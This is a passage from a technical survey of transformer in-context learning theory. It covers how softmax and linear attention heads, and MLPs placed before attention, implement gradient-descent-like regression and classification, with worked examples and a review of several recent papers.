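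Those values of $\mu$ correspond to a learning rate of 16, which suits only this prompt. At a learning rate of 1, the centred step predicts 0.25 for a query of 2, while the plain step predicts 2.5. Centring reduces the prediction so much here because both inputs lie on the same side of zero, so the means contain most of the information. When inputs are drawn independently around zero, centring shortens the average step by only a fraction $1/N$.

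Von Oswald and colleagues proposed this cancellation after comparing trained softmax layers with one gradient step on linear regression. A layer with one head had a clearly higher loss than the gradient step, whichever learning rate and initialisation they tried. With two heads, the loss came much closer to that of the gradient step but did not quite match it, and the predictions also became more similar. The researchers then multiplied each head's key-query matrix by the head's output scale. The off-diagonal entries of the two products were almost equal in size and opposite in sign, so the sum of the matrices was nearly diagonal, as the gradient step requires.

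### The weights that training finds

He, Pan and colleagues (2025) described these weights much more fully in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*. They trained single softmax layers with one to four heads, starting all the matrices from an ordinary random initialisation. Each prompt had 40 examples in five dimensions. The labels had variance 1 before noise, and the noise had variance $\sigma^2=0.1$.

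Each trained head came down to two numbers. Its key-query matrix was $\omega_h$ times the identity on the inputs, and its value and output matrices passed on only the label, multiplied by $\mu_h$. The whole layer therefore predicts

$$\hat y=\sum_h \mu_h\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{\omega_h x_i^\top x_q}}{\sum_i e^{\omega_h x_i^\top x_q}} .$$

In every active head, $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ had the same sign. A positive head adds the labels of examples that point in the query's direction, and a negative head subtracts the labels of examples that point the other way. With two or more heads, the active heads had nearly the same $|\omega_h|$, and the $\mu_h$ summed to about zero. In one four-head model, the $\mu_h$ of one positive head offset those of two negative heads, and the fourth head had weights close to zero. Models with two or more heads made almost the same predictions.

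A lone head ended up with $\omega\approx0.52$ and $\mu\approx1.42$, whereas a pair had $\omega\approx\pm0.13$ and $\mu\approx\pm3.50$. An approximation to the training loss that He and colleagues derived for long prompts shows why:

$$\text{loss}\approx\sigma^2+\Bigl(1-\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Bigr)^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{d^k}{k!}\Bigl(\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h^k\Bigr)^2 .$$

The squared bracket is small when the slope of the prediction is right, which requires $\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h$ to be close to 1. The $k=0$ term is the error from the mean label. A single head can't make both small. A large $\mu$ amplifies the mean label, while a large $\omega$ concentrates attention on a few examples and increases the terms with high $k$. The best compromise for a single head is $\omega=1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.45 in five dimensions.

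Two opposite heads cancel all the even terms, including $k=0$. $\omega$ can then be very small and $\mu$ very large, which leaves the slope unchanged and makes the odd terms from $k=3$ onwards negligible. According to the formula, the best single head has an error of 0.37 and the best pair has an error of 0.22. Noise in the query's label accounts for 0.1 of each, so the second head removes more than half of the remaining error.

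The same formula also explains the order in which the pattern forms. When the initialisation is small, the low-order terms dominate the gradient at first. They push $\sum_h\mu_h$ towards zero and pull each head's $\omega_h$ and $\mu_h$ towards the same sign. The higher-order terms then equalise the sizes of the $\omega_h$. In the trained models, $|\omega|$ first rose and later fell, while $|\mu|$ kept growing. The loss changes little in this last phase, so the final $\omega$ depends on details such as the learning rate and number of training steps.

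### Debiased gradient descent

In the limit of small $\omega$, the layer's prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q,$$

which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. They proved that, among layers whose heads have equal $|\omega_h|$ and include both signs, this limit minimises the approximate loss, with

$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)\,d/N}.$$

In their experiments this comes to 0.879, compared with $2\mu\omega=0.887$ for the trained pair. The proof covers only an approximate loss, but the approximation is accurate when $\omega$ is small, as it was in the trained models.

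The exponential matters little here. He et al. replaced $e^s$ with other functions, such as $1+\tanh(s)$ and $(1+s)^2$, and still divided by the total. Two-head layers learned the same pattern of opposite signs, with effective learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. Like the exponential, these functions have a positive value and a positive slope at zero.

The division by the total also gives softmax an advantage over linear attention. Softmax layers trained on prompts of 40 examples kept improving as test prompts grew to 100 examples, while a linear layer's error started to rise beyond 40. The factor $1/40$ in the linear layer's weights makes its step 2.5 times too long for 100 examples. Softmax has no such factor. Its learning rate stays at the value that suits 40 examples, but the best value for 100 is only slightly higher, about 0.95.

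He and colleagues also compared debiased gradient descent with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest possible average error and is ridge regression in this setting. If $d$ and $N$ grow in a fixed ratio $\xi=d/N$, and $\sigma^2+1/\xi>1$, the ratio of the two errors is at most

$$1+\frac{1}{\sigma^2\,(1+\xi\sigma^2)(1+\sigma^2+1/\xi)} .$$

For the dimensions and noise level of the experiments, the bound is about 2.1. This understates the gap between the layer and ridge regression, because both errors include the noise in the query's label. Excluding that noise, ridge regression has an error of about 0.014 and the two-head layer about 0.12, more than eight times as much. If the labels have no noise, the bound is infinite, since ridge regression can then be exact and one gradient step usually isn't.

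With correlated inputs, the layer learns preconditioned gradient descent. He and colleagues drew inputs in which coordinates $i$ and $j$ had correlation $0.5^{|i-j|}$. The two heads again had opposite signs, but their key-query matrices were now multiples of a matrix $\Omega$ rather than the identity. $\Omega$ was closer to the preconditioner of the best linear layer than to the inverse covariance. The linear layer's preconditioner is the matrix $A$ of Ahn and colleagues with an extra term for noise. For example, the inverse covariance is zero for coordinates two places apart, while both $\Omega$ and the linear layer's preconditioner have small nonzero entries there. He and colleagues conjecture that $\Omega$ and the linear layer's preconditioner are equal but have not proved it.

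### How much a second head gains

Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*, calculated the errors for noiseless labels and Gaussian inputs. Their best single head has an output scale $v$ and a score scale $1/v$. Its error on a long prompt is approximately

$$\frac1N\Bigl(v^2r^{d/2}+r^{d/2+1}\Bigr),\qquad r=\frac{v^2}{v^2-2}.$$

The formula requires $v^2>2$. Their layer also lets the query attend to itself, and for smaller $v$ the average size of that attention score is infinite.

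For five-dimensional inputs, the best choice of $v$ gives an error of about $19/N$. The two-head layer they analysed has output scales $2v$ and $-v$. Minimising their formula for this layer gives an error of about $8/N$, and the score scales of the two heads then have opposite signs, as in the models that He and colleagues trained. Output scales that sum to zero lower the error further, to $6/N$ when the scores are very small, which matches a plain gradient step with a learning rate of one.

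For Gaussian inputs of fixed dimension, a second head reduces the error only by a constant factor, although He and colleagues describe the advantage as a better statistical rate. Weighting Gaussian inputs by $e^{\omega x^\top x_q}$ moves their average from zero to $\omega x_q$, so with an unlimited context the head's weighted average of the labels is exactly $\omega w^\top x_q$. One head with output scale $1/\omega$ therefore has no systematic error in this limit, but it is noisier than a pair of heads for any finite prompt.

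In the standard design, the heads divide the token vector's width among them, so Cui and colleagues recommend a width much larger than the number of heads. With only one head, extra width does not help on this task.

When a prompt contains several regression problems, heads may also divide the problems between them. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proved that, from a specially chosen initialisation, the head that is best for a problem at the start remains best throughout training. It converges to the best solution for a single-head layer trained on that problem alone. The model has as many heads as problems, so no problem has a second head to cancel its mean label.

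He and colleagues studied layers with more heads than problems to solve. Each input in their prompts had six coordinates and two labels, one depending on the first four coordinates and the other on the last four. In a layer with four heads, the heads formed two pairs, and each pair learned debiased gradient descent on the coordinates relevant to its label. In a layer with three heads, one head served as the positive head for one label and the negative head for the other, and the layer still made both predictions by debiased gradient descent.

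### Softmax scores as a kernel

The expansion for small scores keeps only the linear part of the exponential. With larger scores the higher-order terms matter, and attention can fit nonlinear functions.

A feature map $\phi$ turns an input into new coordinates, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ is the inner product of two inputs in those coordinates. For single numbers, the exponential $e^{xx'}$ is a kernel because its series $1+xx'+\tfrac12(xx')^2+\cdots$ is the inner product of the feature vectors $(1,\,x,\,x^2/\sqrt2,\,\dots)$ and $(1,\,x',\,x'^2/\sqrt2,\,\dots)$. Linear regression on these features can fit curves, because the features include every power of $x$.

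A gradient step on the regression weights for such features changes the prediction $f_\ell(x)$ to

$$f_{\ell+1}(x)=f_\ell(x)+r\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(y_i-f_\ell(x_i)\bigr)\,k(x_i,x),$$

where $r$ is the step size. The update uses only the kernel, so nothing has to compute the infinitely many features. This is functional gradient descent, since each step changes the function $f$ directly. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, showed that an attention layer can perform this step exactly if it applies $k$ where linear attention takes a dot product. As in the linear construction, each layer leaves the unexplained part of the labels for the next one. If $k$ is the dot product, the construction reduces to that of von Oswald and colleagues.

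With the exponential kernel, attention can approximate the parabola $y=x^2$, which a linear layer cannot. If the context inputs are $-1$, 0 and 1, the first gradient descent step from zero gives the prediction $r(e^{-x}+e^{x})$, which is $2r$ at $x=0$ and about $7.5r$ at $x=2$ or $x=-2$. After many small steps, the prediction approaches $1.84(\cosh x-1)$. This fits all three examples and gives 0.235 instead of 0.25 at $x=0.5$, but it gives 5.09 instead of 4 at $x=2$.

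The only difference between softmax attention and attention with an exponential kernel is that softmax divides each update by $\sum_j k(x_j,x)$. This makes the step size vary with $x$, so the layer only approximates functional gradient descent.

### Matching the attention to the task

A kernel has to suit the functions it fits. Cheng and colleagues studied labels drawn from a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances determined by a kernel. They proved that if the attention uses the same kernel, the prediction approaches the Bayes optimum as the number of layers grows. The theorem does not establish which kernel is best when there are few layers.

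Cheng and colleagues tested this with data whose covariances were linear, ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) or exponential functions of the dot product. They trained models with linear, ReLU, exponential and softmax attention on each. Among the non-softmax models, the one whose attention matched the data generally did best. On exponential data, three-layer models with softmax attention beat those with exponential attention on prompts of six or more examples. Softmax's advantage shrank with depth, and on prompts of six examples exponential attention was the most accurate from five layers onward. They suspect that softmax makes faster progress per layer but uses each example less effectively. With 14 examples, ReLU attention remained well short of the Bayes optimum on ReLU data at every depth they tried. The theorem doesn't apply to this case because the ReLU of a dot product isn't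 a valid kernel.

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so combining heads with different nonlinearities adds their kernels. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with one linear and one exponential head in each layer. It matched the better single-head model on purely linear and purely exponential data, and beat both single-head models on a mixture in which two coordinates contributed linearly and three exponentially. In a standard transformer every head uses softmax, so heads can differ only in how they project the inputs and scale the scores, though an MLP before the attention can also change the kernel.

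Cheng and colleagues give a partial proof that training finds functional gradient descent. If the layers cannot change the inputs, the paper's construction is a stationary point of the training loss. If they can, some stationary points alternate functional gradient steps with changes to the inputs, much like GD++. In the experiments, training consistently arrived at weights of the predicted form.

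### Classification by kernel gradient descent

Language models choose among a fixed set of tokens, so their task is closer to classification than to regression. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied a task in which each prompt has its own random class directions on a unit sphere. The inputs also lie on the sphere, and each belongs to the class with the nearest direction. In their main experiments, a one-layer, single-head model received 100 labelled points, 20 from each of five classes, and had to classify a new point.

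Each label is now a vector $y_i$ with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The model turns its five outputs into probabilities with a final softmax, and training minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When all the weights are zero, every class has probability $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. One gradient step then predicts

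$$\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\bigr)\,k(x_i,x_q)\Bigr),$$

with $n$ examples and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones. Subtracting $\frac1C\mathbf 1$ shifts all five outputs by the same amount, and the final softmax ignores such shifts. What remains is a sum of labels weighted by the kernel, which attention can compute.

For inputs of length one, the exponential of a dot product equals the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$ up to a constant factor, where $\sigma$ now stands for the kernel's width. A softmax head therefore performs one step of kernel gradient descent, with a learning rate that is smaller when more examples lie close to the query.

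The final softmax is also why one head is enough here. In regression, a second head has to cancel the mean label. In classification with equally many examples of each class, the mean label vector is $(1/C,\dots,1/C)$, which shifts every logit equally and so doesn't change the probabilities.

Dragutinović and colleagues compared trained softmax layers with this algorithm, whose kernel width and rate constant they chose to minimise the loss. On each prompt, the layers and the algorithm had almost the same loss, probability of the correct class and spread of probabilities. Trained linear layers similarly matched one ordinary gradient step. Most softmax models favoured the labels of nearby examples, but some learned to attend to the most distant examples and rule out their classes, much like the negative heads in regression.

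Softmax layers had a lower loss than linear ones. In one ablation, a layer with a well-chosen kernel width but a constant learning rate was nearly as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its loss was higher because it was less confident in its answers. In a second ablation, a layer with a variable rate but a poorly chosen fixed width performed considerably worse. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from learning the width, while the variable rate lets the model be more confident on easy prompts. Linear attention tends to fail where a class occupies a small, dense region, because many moderately close points from other classes outweigh the few closest ones.

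### A convergence proof for nonlinear regression

None of these results on nonlinear tasks proves that training reaches the solution. *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Li, Duan and Liang, 2025) does prove convergence for a broad class of functions, but only under assumptions that make the task much easier.

The model has one softmax head, with a value matrix fixed to read out the labels. Only the matrix that compares inputs is trained, starting from zero. Every input is one of $m$ well-separated vectors, each about equally likely. The function being learned may change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and its value at each of the $m$ vectors must differ clearly from its value at some other one. To reach a loss of order $\varepsilon^2$, the theorem requires $m$ to be at least of order $1/\varepsilon$ and each prompt to contain at least on the order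 of $m^3$ examples. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that means at least 100 distinct inputs and a million examples per prompt.

Under these conditions, gradient descent converges in polynomial time. For relatively flat functions the number of steps is of order

$$\frac{m\log(m/\varepsilon)}{\eta\,\delta^2L^2\Delta^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate of training, $\Delta$ is the distance between the input vectors and $\delta$ limits how far their frequencies in a prompt may stray from the expected ones. Steeper functions separate the labels more clearly, so a larger $L$ speeds up training. Above a threshold of order $1/(\Delta\delta)$, the gradients become so large that training needs smaller steps, and the bound gains an extra factor of about $1/\varepsilon$.

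The trained head puts a share $1-O(\varepsilon)$ of its attention on examples whose input is the same as the query, and returns their label. This works for functions that never occurred in training, but it is a lookup, because the context always contains exact copies of the query and the head never has to estimate the function between known points. The experiments by Li and colleagues used four distinct inputs, prompts of 100 examples and cosine functions of varying steepness. The model also had an MLP and layer normalisation, and both the loss and the attention followed the predicted phases.

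The kernel picture also covers this case. Large scores correspond to a very narrow kernel, which ignores every example that doesn't coincide with the query. The two-head layers of He and colleagues had scores so small that the kernel was almost linear. Whether a softmax head learns large or small scores depends on the training task.

### Copying each label into its input's token

In ordinary text, an earlier layer has to combine each input and its label into one token before any of these constructions can work. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed a single attention head that does this. The sequence alternates between input tokens $x_j$ and label tokens $y_j$, and each token also carries a vector that encodes its position. The key-query matrix makes each input token attend to the next token, which holds its label. The head then writes that label into the slot that held the position vector,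 which produces the token $(x_j,y_j)$ that the gradient step uses.

Softmax suits copying because it can give almost all the weight to a token whose score is much larger than the rest. If the next token scores 10 and twenty others score zero, the next token receives 99.9% of the weight. Linear attention can also copy in principle, provided that the position vectors are orthogonal. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model on alternating tokens, they could get it to learn only with softmax, rather than linear attention, in the first layer.

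The trained model's loss matched that of one gradient step, although it had two layers. Training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens, and the speed varied a lot between random seeds. Shortly before the loss fell to the level of a gradient step, the first layer's output at each token became very sensitive to the next token and remained insensitive to the rest. This is what one would expect if the first layer copies labels and the second takes the step, although measuring the first layer's sensitivity does not show the second layer's algorithm directly.

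In most language models, tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so the label token has to copy the input that came before it, rather than the input token copying the label.

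## MLPs that supply features for regression

Stacking more linear attention layers helps very little in fitting a curve such as the parabola $y=x^2$. Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) proved in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* that such a stack, however deep, never has a lower expected error than the best linear predictor. An MLP before the attention layer removes this limit if it turns each input into features in which the target is linear. Attention can then carry out the same gradient descent on these features instead of the raw inputs.

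### Depth without an MLP

The proof starts from the fact that keys and values come only from the context, so the context tokens never depend on the query. Each layer updates the query token by multiplying its query vector by a matrix built from the context. After any number of layers, the query's input slot therefore holds $Ax_q$ and its label slot holds $b^\top x_q$, where $A$ and $b$ depend on the context but not on $x_q$. The output of $L$ layers is thus linear in the query, even though it can be a polynomial of degree $3^L$ in the whole prompt.

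For any given context, the prediction is therefore a linear function of $x_q$, so its expected squared error is at least that of the best linear function. Longer prompts can't lower this bound, because it holds even when the target is known exactly. Sun and colleagues include a constant 1 in each token, so the function can have an intercept. For $y=x^2$ with standard Gaussian inputs, the best linear function is the constant 1, which has an expected squared error of 2.

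The result holds for any input distribution, as long as the query is independent of the examples and the mask keeps the query out of the keys and values. Without the mask, the query attends to itself, which adds a term cubic in $x_q$, although this is only one of $N+1$ terms in the sum.

Softmax attention and the functional gradient descent of Cheng and colleagues also avoid the limit, because their predictions are nonlinear in the query. Sun and colleagues see a weakness in functional gradient descent, which would need a different attention mechanism for each class of targets. With an MLP, the attention layer can stay unchanged.

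### One gradient step on the output of an MLP

Von Oswald and colleagues proved the basic result. Suppose an MLP with its residual connection turns each token $(x_j,y_j)$ into $(m(x_j),y_j)$, changing the input and leaving the label alone. A linear attention layer with the hand-built weights then takes a gradient step on the loss

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert W\,m(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

Starting from $W=0$, the prediction after one step is

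$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,m(x_i)^\top m(x_q),$$

which is a step of kernel regression with the kernel $k(x,x')=m(x)^\top m(x')$. Nothing in the attention layer has changed. The MLP alone determines the kernel.

Suppose an MLP computes $m(x)=(1,x,x^2)$ and the training points are $-1$, 0 and 1 on the parabola, with labels 1, 0 and 1. The average of $y_i\,m(x_i)$ is $(2/3,\,0,\,2/3)$, so one step predicts $\tfrac{2\eta}{3}(1+x_q^2)$. This has the right symmetric shape, whereas a linear layer on the raw inputs would predict zero everywhere. With a suitable learning rate, repeated steps converge to $x_q^2$, which is exact for every query, unlike the exponential kernel's fit to the same points.

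For repeated gradient descent steps, the features must stay fixed while the labels change. The simplest construction has an MLP only in the first block, followed by plain attention layers. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single layer could equally well be interpreted as kernel smoothing, a much older method that predicts a weighted sum of the labels. They consider this view too narrow because it covers only one layer. Several layers reduce a regression loss step by step, which a smoother does not do.

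### Regression on sine waves

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the idea on a standard task from meta-learning, the study of models that learn how to learn. Each prompt has its own sine wave $y=a\sin(x+\rho)$, with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and $\pi$. The context is ten points with $x$ between $-5$ and 5. A linear map embeds each token in 40 dimensions, an MLP with one hidden layer of 160 neurons transforms the embedding, and one linear attention layer produces the prediction.

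The task is less nonlinear than it looks. Since

$$a\sin(x+\rho)=(a\sin\rho)\cos x+(a\cos\rho)\sin x,$$

every wave is a weighted sum of the same two functions. An MLP that computes $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ on this range would reduce the task to linear regression with two unknown weights.

Two models started from the same initial MLP and embedding weights. Training adjusted all the weights in the first model. In the second, the attention layer was fixed to a hand-built gradient step, and training adjusted only the weights before it. The two models reached similar losses. Their predictions agreed closely both before the attention layer, where the MLP has already put an initial prediction in the query's label slot, and after it. The derivatives of the final predictions with respect to the query also matched well.

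However, this MLP receives whole tokens, which are $(x_i,y_i)$ for an example and $(x_q,0)$ for the query. So in both models, the features of an example can depend on its label, and the MLP can also change the label. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the trained attention layer acts like a gradient step on the MLP's output, but it does not show that this output is a feature map of the inputs alone, as the proposition assumes.

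### A gated MLP that computes every quadratic term

Sun and colleagues worked out a case in which the MLP's features are explicit. They use a gated linear unit, a kind of MLP that multiplies two linear projections of a token entry by entry. Large language models often use a variant called SwiGLU, which passes one of the projections through a smooth nonlinear function first. The version in the proof leaves that function out. If $z$ is the token without its label, the layer computes

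$$z\leftarrow z+(W_0z)\odot(W_1z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The MLP comes before attention, the reverse of the usual order, but in a stack the MLP of one block comes before the attention of the next anyway.

The targets are random quadratic functions of $d$ Gaussian inputs,

$$y=w_0+\sum_i w_ix_i+\sum_{i\le j}w_{ij}x_ix_j,$$

with independent standard normal coefficients. Each token starts as a constant 1, the input $x$, some empty slots and the label. A single row of $W_0$ and $W_1$ can fill one empty slot with any product of two linear functions of $(1,x)$. One row computes $x_1x_2$, for instance, and another computes $(x_1-1)(x_1+1)=x_1^2-1$. For $d=2$ and $x=(3,2)$, the layer turns $(1,3,2,0,0,0)$ into $(1,3,2,8,6,3)$, where the last three entries are $x_1^2-1$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2-1$.

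In general this gives $\binom{d+2}{2}$ features $\phi(x)$, counting the constant and the inputs themselves, and the label is a linear function of them. Attention now takes one preconditioned gradient step,

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Lambda_\phi^{-1}\phi(x_q),$$

where $\Lambda_\phi$ is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$. Subtracting 1 from the squares makes the features uncorrelated, so $\Lambda_\phi$ is diagonal. Its entries are 2 for the squares and 1 for everything else, which means that the preconditioner only has to halve the squares.

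Sun and colleagues give the loss of this block as $\frac{(d+2)(d+1)+d}{2N}$, which is of order $d^2/N$. This is too low because the proof uses only the averages of the products $y_i\phi(x_i)$ where it should use their variation from one example to the next. A direct calculation gives $64/N$ instead of $3.5/N$ for $d=1$, and $874/N$ instead of $17/N$ for $d=4$. For large $d$ the loss grows as $d^4/N$. It still falls in proportion to $1/N$, as most of the later argument requires, and Sun and colleagues observed this when they ran the hand-built block on prompts of different lengths.

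The size of the constant matters in practice. With four variables and 200 examples, the block has a loss of about 4.4, compared with 14 for the best linear predictor and 23 for predicting zero on every query, so the features help a lot. But the labels contain no noise, and least squares on the same 15 features would be exact after 15 examples. As in the linear case, a single gradient step leaves most of the information in the prompt unused.

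This construction is also close to the best that one block can do with a long prompt. Sun and colleagues first fixed the attention weights in a simple form and looked for the best gated layer. With a long enough prompt, that layer must compute all the quadratic features, up to an invertible linear transformation. They then fixed the features and looked for the best attention weights, which approach those that implement the step with $\Lambda_\phi^{-1}$ as the prompt grows. Each result is an optimum for one stage of a two-stage procedure. Ordinary training changes all the weights together, so it need not follow that procedure.

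### Why one block needs wide tokens

Even after the MLP computes the features, linear attention's prediction is still linear in the query's features, so it misses any part of the target that is not a linear combination of them. A token with room for 12 numbers besides the label can hold at most 12 independent features, however complex the MLP is.

Sun and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the loss. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of $F$ uncorrelated features of unit size, with independent weights of variance one. If the MLP's output covers only $D$ of these $F$ dimensions, the block's loss is at least $F-D$, even with an unlimited context. For example, with 15 such features and a width of 12, the loss would be at least 3.

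A quadratic function of four variables also has 15 features, and the paper applies the same formula to it. The true floor is slightly lower than the formula gives, at about 2.3. The constant and the squares overlap because each $x_j^2$ has an average of 1, so a narrow block can drop one combination of these features and add less than a full unit to the loss.

For 100-dimensional inputs there are 5,151 quadratic features, so the model must be wide to hold them all, and the computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the width.

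### Spreading the features over several blocks

Deeper models can get below this floor with narrow tokens, because different blocks can work on different features. In the construction by Sun and colleagues, each token holds $2d+1$ numbers besides the label. The constant and the input take up $d+1$ of them, and the other $d$ serve as scratch space. In block $\ell$ the scratch space contains

$$x_\ell x_1,\;x_\ell x_2,\;\dots,\;x_\ell x_d ,$$

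so after $d$ blocks every product has appeared at least once, and the cycle can start again. With four variables, nine numbers per token are enough for a target with 15 features.

A single gated layer can replace one set of products with the next. The scratch space holds $x_1x$ after the first block, and the layer adds $(x_2-x_1)x$ to turn it into $x_2x$.

The attention layer then updates only the regression weights of the features that are currently present:

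$$w_j\leftarrow w_j-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\quad\text{for features in the current block},$$

while all other weights keep their values. This is block-coordinate descent, a standard variant of gradient descent that improves one group of coordinates at a time. It works here because, as in the linear construction, each layer updates the labels instead of storing weights. By the time the second block overwrites $x_1^2$, the first attention layer has already accounted for that feature's contribution, so later blocks no longer need it.

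The theorem shows that the stack follows these updates exactly, but not how fast the loss falls. One pass through the features is usually not enough, because the features are correlated in a finite prompt, so a later update can change the best value of an earlier weight.

The experiments used tokens of width 12, prompts with 200 examples, and targets that were quadratic functions of three or four variables. The gated models had two, four or six blocks. A linear transformer with six attention layers did far worse than any of them, as the first theorem predicts. Adding blocks lowered the loss substantially, even for three variables, where all ten features fit into every token and depth only adds gradient steps. The deeper models also learned the task for four variables, where the features do not all fit into a token.

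Sun and colleagues did not compare the trained weights with the hand-built ones. Their attention layers could also change the features between blocks, as in GD++, and a mixture of the two methods might explain the results equally well. The experiments confirm that depth can make up for width but do not identify the algorithm the trained models use.

Models trained on longer prompts had a lower loss on long test prompts, but their performance fell quickly when the test prompt was shorter than those in training. Fixed step sizes would produce this pattern, because the features vary more unevenly in a short prompt, so a step that suits 250 examples can overshoot with 100.

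### Higher powers from repeated products

A second gated layer can multiply features the first one computed. Two layers can therefore produce polynomials of degree four, and each further layer can double the degree. With $2d+1$ numbers per token, a stack can run block-coordinate descent on polynomials of any degree, but it needs many blocks. To produce cubic features, one block clears the scratch space, the next fills it with products of two variables, and a third multiplies all of them by another variable. The construction for cubic functions of four variables takes 30 blocks to go through every feature once.

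Sun and colleagues tested whether trained models build up features this way, using a cubic target in four variables with ten terms, two of them products of three variables. They trained two versions of a five-block model with width 15. In one, the gated layers could read the whole token except the label. In the other, the gated layers could read only the slots for the original inputs, so no layer could multiply products from an earlier one.

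The unrestricted model had a much lower loss. The restricted model still improved with longer prompts, which is consistent with it having learned the terms up to second order. The ten terms are uncorrelated and each contributes 1 to the average squared label, so a model with only quadratic features cannot have a loss below 2. The restricted layers can still do everything the quadratic construction requires, so this ablation is more specific than the comparison of depths and supports the claim that later MLPs reuse the features of earlier ones.

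### Whether training finds the right features

A construction assumes someone already knows which features the task needs. In *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied whether training can discover them. In their set-up, all tasks share $k$ unknown features $f(x)$, and each prompt has its own weight vector $v$, with labels $v^\top f(x)$. The model is an MLP with $k$ outputs $h(x)$, followed by one linear attention layer.

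They simplify the problem in three ways. The prompt is infinitely long, so there is no sampling error. The MLP is infinitely wide, so that a distribution over neurons can replace the individual weights. And the attention layer trains so much faster than the MLP that it is always at its optimum. This last assumption is plausible because, for a fixed MLP, finding the best attention matrix is an ordinary least-squares problem. The remaining loss measures how well a linear map can reconstruct the true features from the MLP's output,

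$$\mathcal L(h)=\tfrac12\min_B\,\mathbb E\,\lVert f(x)-B\,h(x)\rVert^2 .$$

It is zero exactly when $h$ is an invertible linear transformation of $f$, so the MLP only has to produce an equivalent set of features, not identical ones.

This loss is not convex, but Kim and Suzuki proved that it has no bad local minima. As long as the MLP's $k$ outputs are linearly independent, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global minimum or has a direction along which the loss curves downwards. This is because the output of an infinitely wide MLP is linear in its distribution of neurons. One can always replace a small share of the neurons with others that compute a suitably transformed copy of the true features, and some such replacement lowers the loss.

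They also argue that training almost never gets stuck at the remaining saddle points. This part is less rigorous because the space of neuron distributions has no standard measure that would make "almost never" precise. Their convergence rates require a modified training procedure that occasionally replaces a small fraction of the neurons with random ones.

Small experiments agreed with the theory. They used 20-dimensional inputs, five features and a model with 500 neurons, trained on 10,000 prompts of 1,000 examples each. Ordinary joint training of the MLP and attention reached a global minimum. A version that kept attention optimal throughout training behaved similarly, which supports the assumption about training speeds. When the true features were linearly dependent, the modified procedure did clearly better than ordinary training.

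Learning can be less smooth with fewer training tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one block with an MLP on a fixed set of 8,192 linear regression tasks, after carefully tuning the learning rate and batch size. The loss on new tasks first rose sharply, then suddenly dropped almost to the loss from a gradient step.

### How pretraining shortens the prompt

Kim and Suzuki's theory assumes infinitely long prompts, so it does not determine how many examples a prompt needs. Oko, Song and colleagues answered this question for a narrower class of targets in *Pretrained Transformer Efficiently Learns Low-Dimensional Target Functions In-Context* (2024). Their targets are single-index functions, which vary along only one direction $\beta$ of the $d$-dimensional input $x$. Each label $y$ is $\sigma(\beta^\top x)$ plus noise, where $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree at most $P$. Both $\sigma$ and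 $\beta$ change from prompt to prompt, but every $\beta$ lies in the same $r$-dimensional subspace, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$.

The analysis splits training into two stages. First, the MLP takes one large gradient step on the training loss, which turns its neurons towards the shared subspace. The polynomials must have no linear component, since otherwise the step would pick out one direction instead of the whole subspace. The attention layer then trains with the MLP fixed, which is a convex problem.

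The trained model performs approximately one gradient step on polynomial features of the subspace. If $h_1,h_2,\dots$ are uncorrelated polynomials of unit size, the prediction is close to

$$\hat y=\sum_n\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h_n(x_i)\,y_i\right)h_n(x_q).$$

The inner average estimates the coefficient of each polynomial from the prompt. The number of examples this takes grows as a power of $r$ but does not depend on $d$. For $r=8$ and polynomial terms of degree two to four, there are 486 coefficients to estimate, compared with 814,320 in 64 dimensions without knowledge of the subspace.

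No method that uses only the prompt can match this when $d$ is large enough, because finding an arbitrary direction in $d$ dimensions takes at least about $d$ examples. The model needs fewer examples in the prompt because of its pretraining, which requires a number of tasks and examples that grows as a power of $d$. The linear transformers of the earlier sections had no comparable advantage over ordinary regression on the prompt, since their task weights could point in any direction.

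Oko and colleagues also trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with 22.3 million parameters on such functions. With $r=8$, its error at a given prompt length was nearly the same for 16, 32 and 64 input dimensions. With 64 dimensions, it needed more examples as $r$ rose from 2 to 4 to 8. In a separate comparison, it needed fewer examples than kernel ridge regression or a two-layer network trained on the prompt alone, which both got worse as the dimension grew. These results match the theory's main prediction, but they do not show that the larger model uses the same algorithm, because it has softmax attention and many more layers.

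### Features from pretraining and features from the prompt

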